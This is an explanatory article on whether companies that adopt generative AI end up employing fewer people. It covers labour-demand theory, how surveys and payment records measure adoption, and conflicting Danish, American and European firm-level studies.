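# Whether companies that adopt AI end up with fewer jobs, and why executives say nobody yet knows

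## How AI can change the number of jobs in a firm, and how this is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Companies have adopted it quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists disagree about how it affects employment at those companies. Some studies find that firms that adopt AI shrink, while others find that adopters grow or that competitors that did not adopt it lose jobs. Much of the disagreement arises because studies define adopters differently and compare them with different groups of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and more than nine in ten reported no effect on employment at their own firms so far.

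### Three channels

An AI tool can change a firm's need for labour in three ways. First, and most directly, staff need fewer hours for each unit of output. If a clerk who took an hour to process an insurance claim now takes 48 minutes, and the insurer handles no more claims than before, it needs fewer clerks. Second, lower costs let a firm cut its prices, and customers may then buy more. Economists call the resulting extra work the scale effect. Third, the tasks themselves can change, as when a firm takes on work that did not exist before or regroups the remaining tasks into different jobs.

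In the theory of labour demand in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), machines displace people from some tasks, higher productivity raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks, and new tasks create work for people. A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for employment than an excellent one. If the replaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they were, the firm cuts jobs but its costs hardly fall, so it has little room to lower prices and attract more business.

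Regrouping matters because most jobs consist of several tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. The model calculates a worker's output by multiplying together the quality of each task, so doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others. Suppose a worker divides 40 hours equally among four tasks and a machine takes over one of them. The other three then get 13 hours and 20 minutes each instead of 10 hours, and their quality rises in proportion. Total output increases as long as the machine's quality is above about 42% of the worker's old quality on its task. If a job has only one task, however, automating that task eliminates the job. Employers also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the first, because they save the whole wage only when every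 task is automated.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 66% of firms that use AI say they do so solely to augment tasks, and that most of those that have replaced tasks have replaced only a few. These figures don't show whether headcount will rise or fall, because a tool that only helps a clerk still cuts the hours needed per claim.

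### The elasticity formula

The scale effect makes up for the saved hours only if customers respond strongly enough to a lower price. Economists usually measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) gives the simplest version of the argument.

Let each worker produce *A* units, so that *A* stands for productivity. Suppose that labour is the only input and that competition pushes the price down to cost. The price is then the wage divided by *A*. The number of workers needed, *L*, is the quantity customers demand at that price, divided by *A*. If the elasticity is constant and wages do not change, demand grows in proportion to A^e, and dividing by *A* gives:

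L is proportional to A^(e−1)

For a business with 100 workers and a tool that raises productivity by 25%, the price falls by 20%, and the rest depends on *e*:

| Elasticity *e* | Change in units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | 89 |
| 1 | +25% | 100 |
| 2 | +56% | 125 |

A product can move from the bottom row to the top over time. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. While cloth was expensive, people found new uses for it each time the price fell. During the 19th century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption rose 100-fold, so the mills hired more workers. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further productivity gains mostly removed jobs. The formula alone can't show whether demand for software or legal advice today is closer to demand for cloth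 in 1810 or in 1995.

It also leaves out other factors, some of which can reverse the answer. If wages make up only half of the cost of each unit and other costs stay the same, a 25% productivity gain lowers the price by 10% instead of 20%. With an elasticity of 2, the business then needs 99 workers instead of 125, even before counting the cost of the AI. A firm with little competition may keep the savings as profit, in which case its price and sales stay the same and it needs only 80 workers.

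Bessen's model also assumes that technology makes workers more productive without replacing them outright. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems can fill whole positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, which would create jobs under the formula, but by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4. Demand still determines how much unemployment rises in that simulation, but an elasticity just above 1 is no longer enough to prevent the rise.

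### What counts as a lost job

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs on a given date. The net change in headcount over a period is hires minus separations, a term that covers everyone who leaves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* divides separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, such as retirements and deaths.

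Most departures are voluntary. Of the 5.3 million separations in the United States in September 2026, 3.4 million were quits and 1.6 million were layoffs or discharges, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September as Quits Rise* (2026). A firm can therefore shrink quite fast by not replacing people who leave. For example, a firm with 200 employees might lose 30 a year to quits and retirements and normally hire 30 replacements. If it buys an AI tool and hires only 18, its headcount after a year is 188, a fall of 6% without any layoffs.

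Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that tallies of announced layoffs miss this kind of decline. The tallies can also include firms that have grown, such as one that dismisses 20 people in one department and hires 25 in another. In the low-elasticity case of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 lost jobs and layoffs for 8.6.

The official statistics count agency staff and outside contractors at the company that formally employs them, which also makes AI's effect on a firm's jobs harder to measure. If a bank replaces an outsourced call centre with a chatbot, the contractor's headcount falls and the bank's stays the same.

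Net job loss means jobs removed minus jobs added, and its size depends on which firms are counted. Suppose four rival firms employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, undercuts the others and grows to 110, while each of its rivals falls to 95. The adopter has gained 10 jobs, but the industry as a whole has lost 5. Economists call growth at competitors' expense business stealing. A single firm usually faces a higher elasticity of demand than its industry does, because a price cut brings in rivals' customers as well as new ones. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but all of them do the same and the gains cancel out.

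The effect on employment across the whole economy may be different again, because customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on others, and new companies open. Yotzov and colleagues caution that the forecasts they collected from executives cover neither effect, because they asked only about existing firms. A study's finding that adopters grow and a claim that AI reduces employment across an industry can therefore both be true.

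### Who counts as an adopter

About 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a fortnightly questionnaire with a sample of 1.2 million businesses. A month earlier, the figure was 78% in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) explains why the figures differ.

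Estimates of AI adoption depend partly on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a manufacturer that used a chatbot only for marketing could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and reported adoption in manufacturing was 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, higher in the new series than in the old. The Atlanta survey is broader still, listing seven technologies that include robotics and autonomous vehicles. Its figure for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, is 54%.

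The two headline numbers also weight firms differently. The Census figure of 18% counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta figure weights firms by employment, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Weighting by employment gives a higher figure because firms with 250 or more employees adopt AI more often and employ 56% of workers, though they make up only 0.9% of US firms. Allen thinks the difference in weighting and the make-up of the samples are the most likely main cause of the gap. But weighting alone explains only part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted Census figure of 32%, which is still 46 points below the Atlanta figure, and counting each Atlanta respondent equally lowers that survey's rate only to 69%. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences in the questions and in who answers them.

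The two surveys have quite different respondents. The Atlanta Fed recruits managers by telephone and verifies who they are, and about 70% of its respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They can see the whole firm, but Allen suspects that leaders now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten does not know whether the business uses AI, and only around 10% of the businesses approached during the AI supplement replied. It is hard to tell which survey is more accurate for the typical firm, but the Census sample resembles the population of US businesses much more closely, which is a reason to prefer it for that purpose.

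Other researchers measure adoption without surveys. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) uses payment records and counts a firm as an adopter once it has paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three consecutive months. The records show when a firm started paying and how much it spent, but they miss free tools and cover only customers of one payments company, Ramp. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) looks for job adverts that require AI skills, which is a much stricter test.

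| Measure | What makes a firm an adopter | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts (Liu and Webber) | Has asked for AI skills | 5.5% of firms in 2025 |
| Census survey, new wording (Allen; Lichtenberg) | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% at the end of 2025, 25% by December 2026 |
| Payment records (Kharazian and colleagues) | Paid AI vendors $100 a month for three months | Between the Census and executive figures, in a sample that leans towards technology firms |
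| Executive survey, four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Uses at least one listed AI technology | 69% of firms around the turn of 2026 |

How adoption is measured also affects the results on jobs. A survey's adopters include businesses where someone only drafted a few emails with a chatbot, and averaging over all adopters makes any effect of serious use look smaller. Some studies have no data on adoption and instead follow AI-exposed occupations, where AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Kharazian and colleagues object that two firms with identical staff then look equally exposed, even if only one of them has bought AI.

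### Comparing adopters with other firms

Once a study has identified which firms adopted AI, it has to estimate what would have happened to them without it. Firms that never adopted AI are a poor guide because they already differed from adopters beforehand, a problem called selection. In the payment data, the typical adopter's headcount had grown by 6.0% in the year before it adopted, compared with 1.6% a year at the typical firm that never did. Adopters were also more than three times as likely to have venture capital backing. Liu and Webber found a small positive link between AI adoption and later job postings, but declined to call it causal because firms that invest in AI may be more likely to hire anyway.

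The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in employment at adopters with the change in a comparison group. Suppose adopters averaged 200 employees before adoption and 220 two years later, a rise of 10%, while the comparison group went from 100 to 106, a rise of 6%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 6%, on the assumption that general business conditions would have given adopters that much growth anyway, and attributes the remaining 4 percentage points to AI. Comparing only the final sizes would wrongly credit AI with making adopters about twice as large, when they were already twice as large before adoption. Looking only at adopters would credit AI with all of their 10% growth.

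The subtraction measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. With the growth rates from the payment data, a tool that had no effect would appear to add 4.4 points a year. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compare adopters with firms that adopt later, using only the months before those firms do so, and check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the first group adopted. This removes lasting differences between firms that want AI and firms that do not. It does not correct for a company buying AI in the same month that it wins a large contract and plans to double its staff.

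Business stealing can also distort the comparison, even when the firms are perfectly matched. Among the four rivals above, the adopter grew by 10% and the others shrank by 5%, so difference-in-differences would put the effect of AI at plus 15 percentage points, even though the industry as a whole lost jobs.

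## The evidence that adopting firms employ fewer people

The best evidence that adopters end up with fewer staff comes from Denmark. Three economists at the country's central bank compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with similar firms that reported no AI use (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Danmarks Nationalbank, September 2026). By late 2025, employment had dropped about 11% further below its earlier trend at the adopters than at the other firms, because the adopters had hired fewer people.

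### Danish adopters in monthly wage records

Bonin and colleagues linked Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' technology use to an official register of every wage payment in the country, which gives each firm's employment month by month. Statistics Denmark kept its survey questions on AI in 2022, when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped them. The Danish survey therefore shows which firms first used AI in 2023. Those firms can't be identified elsewhere in Europe because the 2022 data are missing. *Prompting Change* (2026), a version of the study that they presented in June, covered about 4,000 surveyed firms and 800,000 workers.

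The comparison covers firms that adopted AI in 2023 because firms change their headcount slowly, and more recent adopters have not had time to respond. By 2025, no suitable firms were left to compare new adopters with, either. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) puts it at 59% in September 2026.

Adopters were larger than other firms from the start and had more educated staff. The authors therefore estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm later departed from it. A firm that had 40 employees in January 2023 and had been growing by 5% a year would have about 46 at the end of 2025 if it stayed on trend. If it has 41, it is 11% below trend, although it has grown. If similar firms without AI are 3% below their trends, the gap is 8 percentage points.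 The study's results are all gaps of this kind, so an adopter that is below trend may still employ more people than before.

| Adopters | Employment relative to trend, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All, after two years | −6% |
| All, by late 2025 | −11% |
| Fewer than 100 full-time staff, by late 2025 | about −15% |
| 100 or more full-time staff, by late 2025 | no measurable gap |
| All, AI-exposed occupations only | −25% |
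| All, other occupations only | −7% |

At firms that adopted AI, the number of employees who had joined within the past two years fell about 24% below trend, and the average age of staff rose. Departures did not drive the decline. The drop was sharpest among young university graduates. Among the smaller adopters, the fastest-growing firms kept pace with the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the shortfall appeared at firms with average or below-average growth.

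*Prompting Change* found no effect on wages, but it notes that its method could hardly have detected one kind of effect. If AI lowers the going rate for translators, for example, adopters and non-adopters in the same industry both pay the lower rate, so comparing them would not reveal the drop.

Most studies of AI adoption use annual company accounts, which could not have revealed the gap in employment. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis using the same firms' accounts, the confidence band ran from roughly −8% to +5%. That range includes the 6% shortfall after two years, no effect, and modest growth. Accounts give only one employment figure a year, so a trend for 2021 and 2022 is based on two figures instead of 24 monthly ones. Studies that found no effect in annual accounts may therefore have been unlikely to detect one.

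The authors do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm's owners may choose a strategy that includes both AI and slower hiring, in which case hiring might have slowed even without AI. A less likely explanation is that struggling firms turned to AI to save money. *Who Adopts AI?*, by Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, found that adoption in Denmark depends mainly on firms' capabilities, such as their digital infrastructure and their staff's education, and much less on their performance.

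The trend is also open to some doubt, because it projects three years from only two, and those two, 2021 and 2022, were years of recovery from the pandemic. If future adopters grew unusually fast in those years and then returned to normal growth, they would fall further below the projected line every month even if AI had no effect. The measured gap did widen roughly in a straight line, which fits this explanation. The two groups followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is only limited reassurance, because a line fitted to a firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 will lie close to that employment whatever happens later. The difference between occupations is harder to explain this way, because a return to normal growth would have to affect AI-exposed occupations more than three times as much as the rest. A hiring boom for programmers and analysts in 2021 and 2022 could account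 for some of that difference.

The size of the gap also depends on the method. The two-year estimate was 8% in June and 6% in September. When *Prompting Change* reweighted the non-adopters to resemble adopters in size, hours and wages before 2023, the estimate rose to about 14%. All the estimates show lower employment at adopting firms.

Another Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or for the firms that adopted them. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years. The dates explain part of the conflict with the central bank's results, because the gap the bank found almost doubled during 2025, after the study's records end. But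 that gap was already about 6% at the end of 2024, so the dates can't explain all of the conflict. Firm size may matter too, because a survey that samples workers reaches large employers more often than small ones, and the central bank's economists also found no gap at large employers.

### Small firms, large firms and the whole economy

An average across firms can differ a lot from an average across jobs. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI, 90 with 30 employees each and 10 with 500 each. If employment at the small firms ends up 15% below trend and the large firms stay on trend, the average firm is 13.5% below trend. But the small firms employ only 2,700 of the 7,700 people, so the shortfall is 405 jobs, or about 5% of the total. Large firms employ more than half of all workers in the United States, so a result that holds only for small firms would leave most jobs there unaffected.

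Bonin and colleagues found that large Danish adopters did change, however, moving employment from AI-exposed occupations to others while total headcount stayed on trend. A company with several departments can hire in sales instead of bookkeeping, while a firm with 20 employees may leave the bookkeeping post empty. That explanation for the difference between small and large firms is plausible but untested, and the difference is less certain than the overall gap. In June the authors reported the same broad decline when they gave larger firms more weight, which is hard to reconcile with no effect at large firms.

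Total employment in Denmark shows no clear effect, because the adopters that fell behind have too few workers to move the national figure. Industries with many AI-exposed jobs did lose employment compared with other industries, but by the paper's estimate, adoption explains only about a quarter of that difference. If employment in an exposed industry fell 4 percentage points further below trend than in a less exposed one, about 1 point would come from adopters doing worse than their competitors. The other 3 points would come from exposed industries having more firms that were shrinking anyway. Using an industry's exposure to AI as a stand-in for its use of AI would therefore overstate the effect of adoption about fourfold.

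Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, takes the national figures to mean that people who might have joined adopters found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, reports that she sees the results as a sign that firms are adapting to AI, not that it has begun to take jobs in Denmark. If she is right about where the workers went, the gap between adopters and non-adopters overstates the number of jobs lost. When an adopter decides not to hire five people and a competitor without AI hires them instead, the difference between the two firms grows by ten, but the industry has lost no jobs.

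### Junior staff at American adopters

Slower hiring is also the main finding of the largest American study on this side of the debate. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) examined 281,111 US firms. They counted staff from LinkedIn résumés and detected AI adoption from job adverts. The figures below come from the May 2026 version.

The researchers searched almost 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found 603,152 that used them. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 in which the employer wanted someone to build generative AI into its own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had published at least one of these adverts by March 2025. Only 10,433 firms (3.7%) had, but they are large and account for about 16% of positions. This method misses firms whose staff use chatbots without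 any formal project. Some of those firms are in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the true one.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at future adopters and other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. In a second test, which dated each firm's adoption from its first advert of this kind, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption and was down 8% after eight. The decline was steeper in occupations where AI can do more of the work. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' adverts for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts.

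Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if their hiring had changed as it did at other firms. About 1.1 fewer juniors also left each quarter, so the net loss was 2.9. The paper's figure of about 80% for the fall in hiring is relative to the average for all firms, which is 5.1 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hire roughly 15 juniors a quarter, so their fall is closer to 25%. The smaller figure fits the other results better. An average adopter has around 225 junior staff, and a net loss of 2.9 per quarter adds up to about 8% of them after six quarters.

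The study is weaker evidence about total headcount. Juniors make up 41% of staff at the average adopter, so a 9% fall in their number lowers headcount by just under 4%, and a rise of about 6% in senior staff would offset that. Senior employment was growing faster at adopters than elsewhere. But total job adverts also fell at adopters relative to other firms from early 2023, which suggests that they wanted fewer new hires overall.

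### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), Jonathan Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Giulia Maria Guerrini of the European Central Bank looked directly at total headcount across more than 90 countries. They used transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls, in which the managers of listed companies discuss their results with analysts. They used a language model to classify whether a company was actually using or investing in AI or only talking about it, and its classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described such use in two consecutive quarters.

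The study matched 1,296 adopters with companies that never met this test but were in the same sector and had similar size, profit margins and recent growth. Over the whole period, adopters' employment growth was about 1 percentage point a year lower after adoption. The study then split the results at the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| Annual growth at adopters compared with matched companies | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
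|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (weak evidence) |

Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour once generative tools arrived. The employment figures alone don't establish such a change. The estimates for the two periods differ by less than 0.4 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty about that difference, so the slowdown could have been much the same in both. The change in revenue is clearer. Adopters used to fall behind on sales and no longer do, but they still add staff more slowly than their matched competitors. In terms of the elasticity formula, they need fewer people for each unit sold and have not gained enough extra business to offset this.

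A slowdown of 0.7 points a year adds up to about 2% after three years, far less than the 11% in Denmark. Listed companies are mostly much bigger than the Danish firms that fell behind, and the effect depends on size within this sample too. Employment growth slowed by 1.9 points a year in the middle third of companies by assets. The largest third had no measurable slowdown, and the estimate for the smallest third is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The overall slowdown remains when American technology companies are excluded, at 0.8 points instead of 1.

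Earnings calls are an imperfect measure of adoption because managers choose what to mention. An executive who is already planning to cut costs has a good reason to tell investors about AI, and matching firms on past growth doesn't account for that plan. The authors list such hidden restructuring among their caveats.

### The general slowdown in hiring

Companies hired fewer people in 2023 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates had risen steeply, and technology companies were correcting for their hiring boom during the pandemic. Firms that want to economise usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts people at the start of their careers most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) mentions the objection that weak entry-level hiring may reflect these wider forces instead of AI. This objection is strongest against payroll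 studies that compare young workers across occupations but lack data on which employers use AI.

Difference-in-differences subtracts a slowdown that affects all firms equally, so the objection holds only if the slowdown hit juniors at adopters harder than juniors at other firms. That is possible, since 24% of the American adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter, let juniors and seniors in each sector follow separate trends, and still found the 9% decline. They also found that after unexpected interest rate increases between 2015 and 2021, junior employment did not fall any more at future adopters than at other firms.

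This reply answers the simple version of the objection but leaves gaps. The sectors are broad. "Information," for example, includes newspapers as well as software companies, and only the software companies had a hiring boom. The interest rate surprises between 2015 and 2021 were also small compared with the increases of 2022 and 2023, and a firm that ignores a small change may still freeze hiring after a large one.

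Wang and colleagues measured how many of the tasks in each of 9.4 million US job adverts could be done much faster with generative AI. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs relative to others, and another 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Interest rates don't easily explain the changes in tasks, because a general slowdown would reduce the number of adverts without necessarily changing what they ask for. The shift between jobs is more ambiguous, because a slump in technology and finance would also remove many exposed jobs. The study also doesn't separate employers that use AI from those that don't.

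The timing of the American decline is the hardest part to reconcile with AI replacing people's work. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when most of the 10,433 firms had not yet published the advert that the study uses to classify them as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers acted on expectations. A firm that thinks AI will soon do a junior's work may prefer to leave a vacancy unfilled now than to dismiss someone in two years. Their data can't test this, but it would explain why the decline came through reduced hiring. Part of the decline would then reflect what managers believed about AI in 2023, and the authors point out that it may prove temporary if those managers overestimated how soon AI would take over the work.

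## The evidence that adopting firms grow

US companies that spend heavily on AI have grown faster than similar companies that had not yet adopted it. Kharazian and colleagues found this by linking payment records to staff data for 21,559 firms. Over the first two years, the heavy spenders employed about 10% more people than the comparison group, whereas Danish adopters fell 11% further below trend than other firms. Most other studies on this side of the debate found no change in employment or a small rise.

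### Heavy spenders in American payment records

Two of the study's authors, Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens, work for Ramp, the payments company. The third, Lisa Simon, is chief economist of Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from public online profiles. They combined the two companies' data month by month from January 2021 to February 2026.

In the sample, 5,633 firms met the study's $100-a-month threshold for adoption. The authors divided each adopter's average AI spending over its first three months by its headcount just before adoption, and classed the top third as high-intensity. These firms tended to buy coding agents and direct access to AI models for their own software, while the others mostly had chatbot subscriptions. The authors compared each group only with firms that later joined the same group, and allowed for differences between sectors.

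| | Heavy spenders | Lighter spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $34 | $3 |
| Median growth in the year before adoption | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Headcount compared with later adopters | +10.2% | −0.6% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Entry-level headcount compared with later adopters | +12.0% | −1.7% (not distinguishable from zero) |

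The choice of comparison group matters most for firms that spent less on AI. They appear to gain 6.5% when compared with firms that never adopted AI, but nothing when compared with later adopters.

The 10.2% is an average over the months after adoption, and early months count for more because more firms have reached them. The gap was 2% after three months, 7% after six, 21% after twelve and 32% after eighteen. It reached 57% after two years, but that estimate is much less certain.

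These effects are very large for such a small amount of spending. At a firm with 27 employees, a 32% gap means eight or nine extra people, who would cost more than $1 million a year at these firms' average salary of about $126,000. The same firm starts out spending around $11,000 a year on AI. Even if that spending later rises several times over, AI could explain the extra staff only if it brought in business worth far more than it costs. Otherwise, many of these firms must have been about to grow anyway.

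The paper's checks give some support to that second possibility. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders differed from the comparison group's by more than chance would normally explain. The lighter spenders showed no such difference in any month.

The measure of intensity may also favour firms that are about to expand, because it divides spending after adoption by headcount before adoption. Suppose a firm with 20 employees plans to hire ten more and buys 30 licences. It appears to spend 50% more per head than a firm of the same size that buys 20, so it is more likely to be in the top third. When the new staff arrive, the study counts them as growth after adoption. The study sorts later adopters the same way, but uses only their months before adoption, when their expansion may not have begun.

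### How many jobs the growth covers

*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a headline result of 10% employment growth at companies that use AI, then adds that heavy spenders account for all of it. Before adoption, the heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people in total, and the lighter spenders about 768,000. A 10.2% gain at the heavy spenders is therefore about 4,500 jobs, or 0.6% of the adopters' combined workforce. The estimated 0.6% fall at the lighter spenders would cancel out that gain, though the estimate is too uncertain to establish any loss. The data are good evidence against large job losses at these adopters, but they don't show that adopters as a group added many jobs.

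The growth is also clearest in the Information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there gained 13.4%, with no sign of a difference before adoption. The estimates for professional and technical services (7%) and finance (−3%) were not distinguishable from zero. But the Information estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 27%, so the other sectors could have similar gains that the study is too small to detect.

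The sample leans towards technology firms and firms backed by venture capital. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of adopters, and 64% of the heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services. The sample also excludes a firm in any month when it has fewer than five employees or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, which removes failing start-ups from the average. The same rule applies to the comparison firms, so it is unclear whether this biases the result up or down.

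Some job losses may fall on people outside the firm. Kharazian and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Stevens, *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which used Ramp's records to follow companies that had spent heavily on freelance marketplaces. After ChatGPT's release, these companies adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. For each dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI.

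### Entry-level jobs

The entry-level share of the workforce rose by 1.15 percentage points at the heavy spenders. This conflicts with the 9% relative fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters. The findings may differ partly because the two studies describe different kinds of firm. Among Ramp's lighter spenders, which are closer in size to Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters, the entry-level share fell by 0.5 points and the share of managers and other senior staff rose by 0.7.

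Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) also reports a shift towards experienced staff, with senior employment at companies adopting AI rising by 6.7% over five years and junior employment falling by 3%. A company can therefore employ fewer juniors and still grow overall. At these rates, one that began with equal numbers of senior and junior staff would have grown by almost 2%.

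*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that adopters hired fewer early-career workers from outside, while departures did not rise, and that their demand shifted towards candidates with advanced degrees and industry experience. The study was designed to separate the effect of adoption from the kind of firm that adopts. Kharazian believes that the heavy spenders in his data recruit young people because young people know how to use AI. The payment and headcount records can't be used to test that because they don't cover applicants' skills.

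### European firms and their American counterparts

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study of Europe, took a different approach to the problem that thriving firms may be more likely to adopt AI. The researchers work for the European Investment Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They matched company accounts with a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, all outside the financial sector. They counted a firm as an adopter if it used big data analytics and AI in its operations, a definition much broader than using chatbots. By this measure, 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones were adopters.

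The researchers matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, management and financing. They used the adoption rate among those American firms as a stand-in, which economists call an instrumental variable, for the European firm's own decision to adopt AI. Suppose 60% of the American counterparts of one Spanish manufacturer use AI, but only 20% of the counterparts of another. If AI raises productivity, European firms like the first should on average be more productive than firms like the second. A large order that leads one Spanish firm to buy AI can't distort this comparison, because it doesn't affect whether American firms adopt AI.

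Adoption raised labour productivity by 4%. Employment did not change in the short run, and workers at adopters earned higher wages. With the same number of workers each producing 4% more, a firm's total output must also have risen by about 4%, which is what the elasticity formula gives when *e* is 1. The paper attributes the higher productivity to capital deepening, meaning that firms gave each worker more equipment, software or other capital.

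The method deals well with events at a single firm but less well with worldwide trends. If global demand for a kind of product rises, American producers may adopt AI while European producers grow for the same reason. The match is also coarse, with about 15 European firms for each American one.

The finding on employment is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if adopters' sales had not grown, a 4% productivity gain would have let them cut staff by only about 4%. A change of that size could easily go undetected in annual company accounts, as a larger one did in Denmark.

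*Artificial Intelligence*, a European Central Bank blog post by Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), drew on a survey of 5,000 firms. Overall, firms that used AI were no more likely than others to create or cut jobs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026). Frequent users were 4% more likely than average to hire. That figure measures the likelihood of hiring, so it can't be compared with Ramp's 10% difference in headcount.

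### Job adverts and annual reports

Liu and Webber, economists at the Federal Reserve, looked for signs that AI had reduced recruitment across the United States. They counted the jobs that more than a million firms advertised each month between September 2023 and November 2025. They then tested whether a firm advertised more or fewer jobs after a larger share of its adverts listed AI skills.

Job adverts rose slightly one month later, but the effect had disappeared after twelve. Only 1.6% of the average firm's adverts ask for AI skills, so even if AI caused the whole increase, it would have added between 0.04% and 0.13% to the number of adverts. Among firms that had asked for AI skills at least once, the share is 8.6%, but the rise after a month is still only about 0.7%. Liu and Webber call their findings "precisely-estimated null effects". They also compared 72 industries and found no drop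 in adverts where adoption was higher, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small fall or a rise of more than 10%.

The brief rise in adverts doesn't match the growth in Ramp's data, where the gap keeps widening for two years. One would expect a brief rise if firms ask for AI skills during a round of hiring and then return to normal. The study also begins too late to include the decline in adverts that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at adopters from early 2023. It mainly compares each firm with itself in other months, so it would not detect a lasting drop that happened before September 2023.

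*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used annual reports to track AI adoption at 510 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from 2016 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to score the passages on AI in each report from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (deep integration throughout the business). US law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration. In 2025, 21% of the companies scored 4 or 5.

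Technology companies had more staff at every higher level of adoption. After adjustment for general year-to-year changes, headcount was about 28% higher at a score of 4 than at a score of 1, and about 44% higher at a score of 5. Outside technology, companies with scores of 2 to 4 had between 2% and 6% fewer staff than at a score of 1. Those with a score of 5 had about 20% more, but there were only 19 of them.

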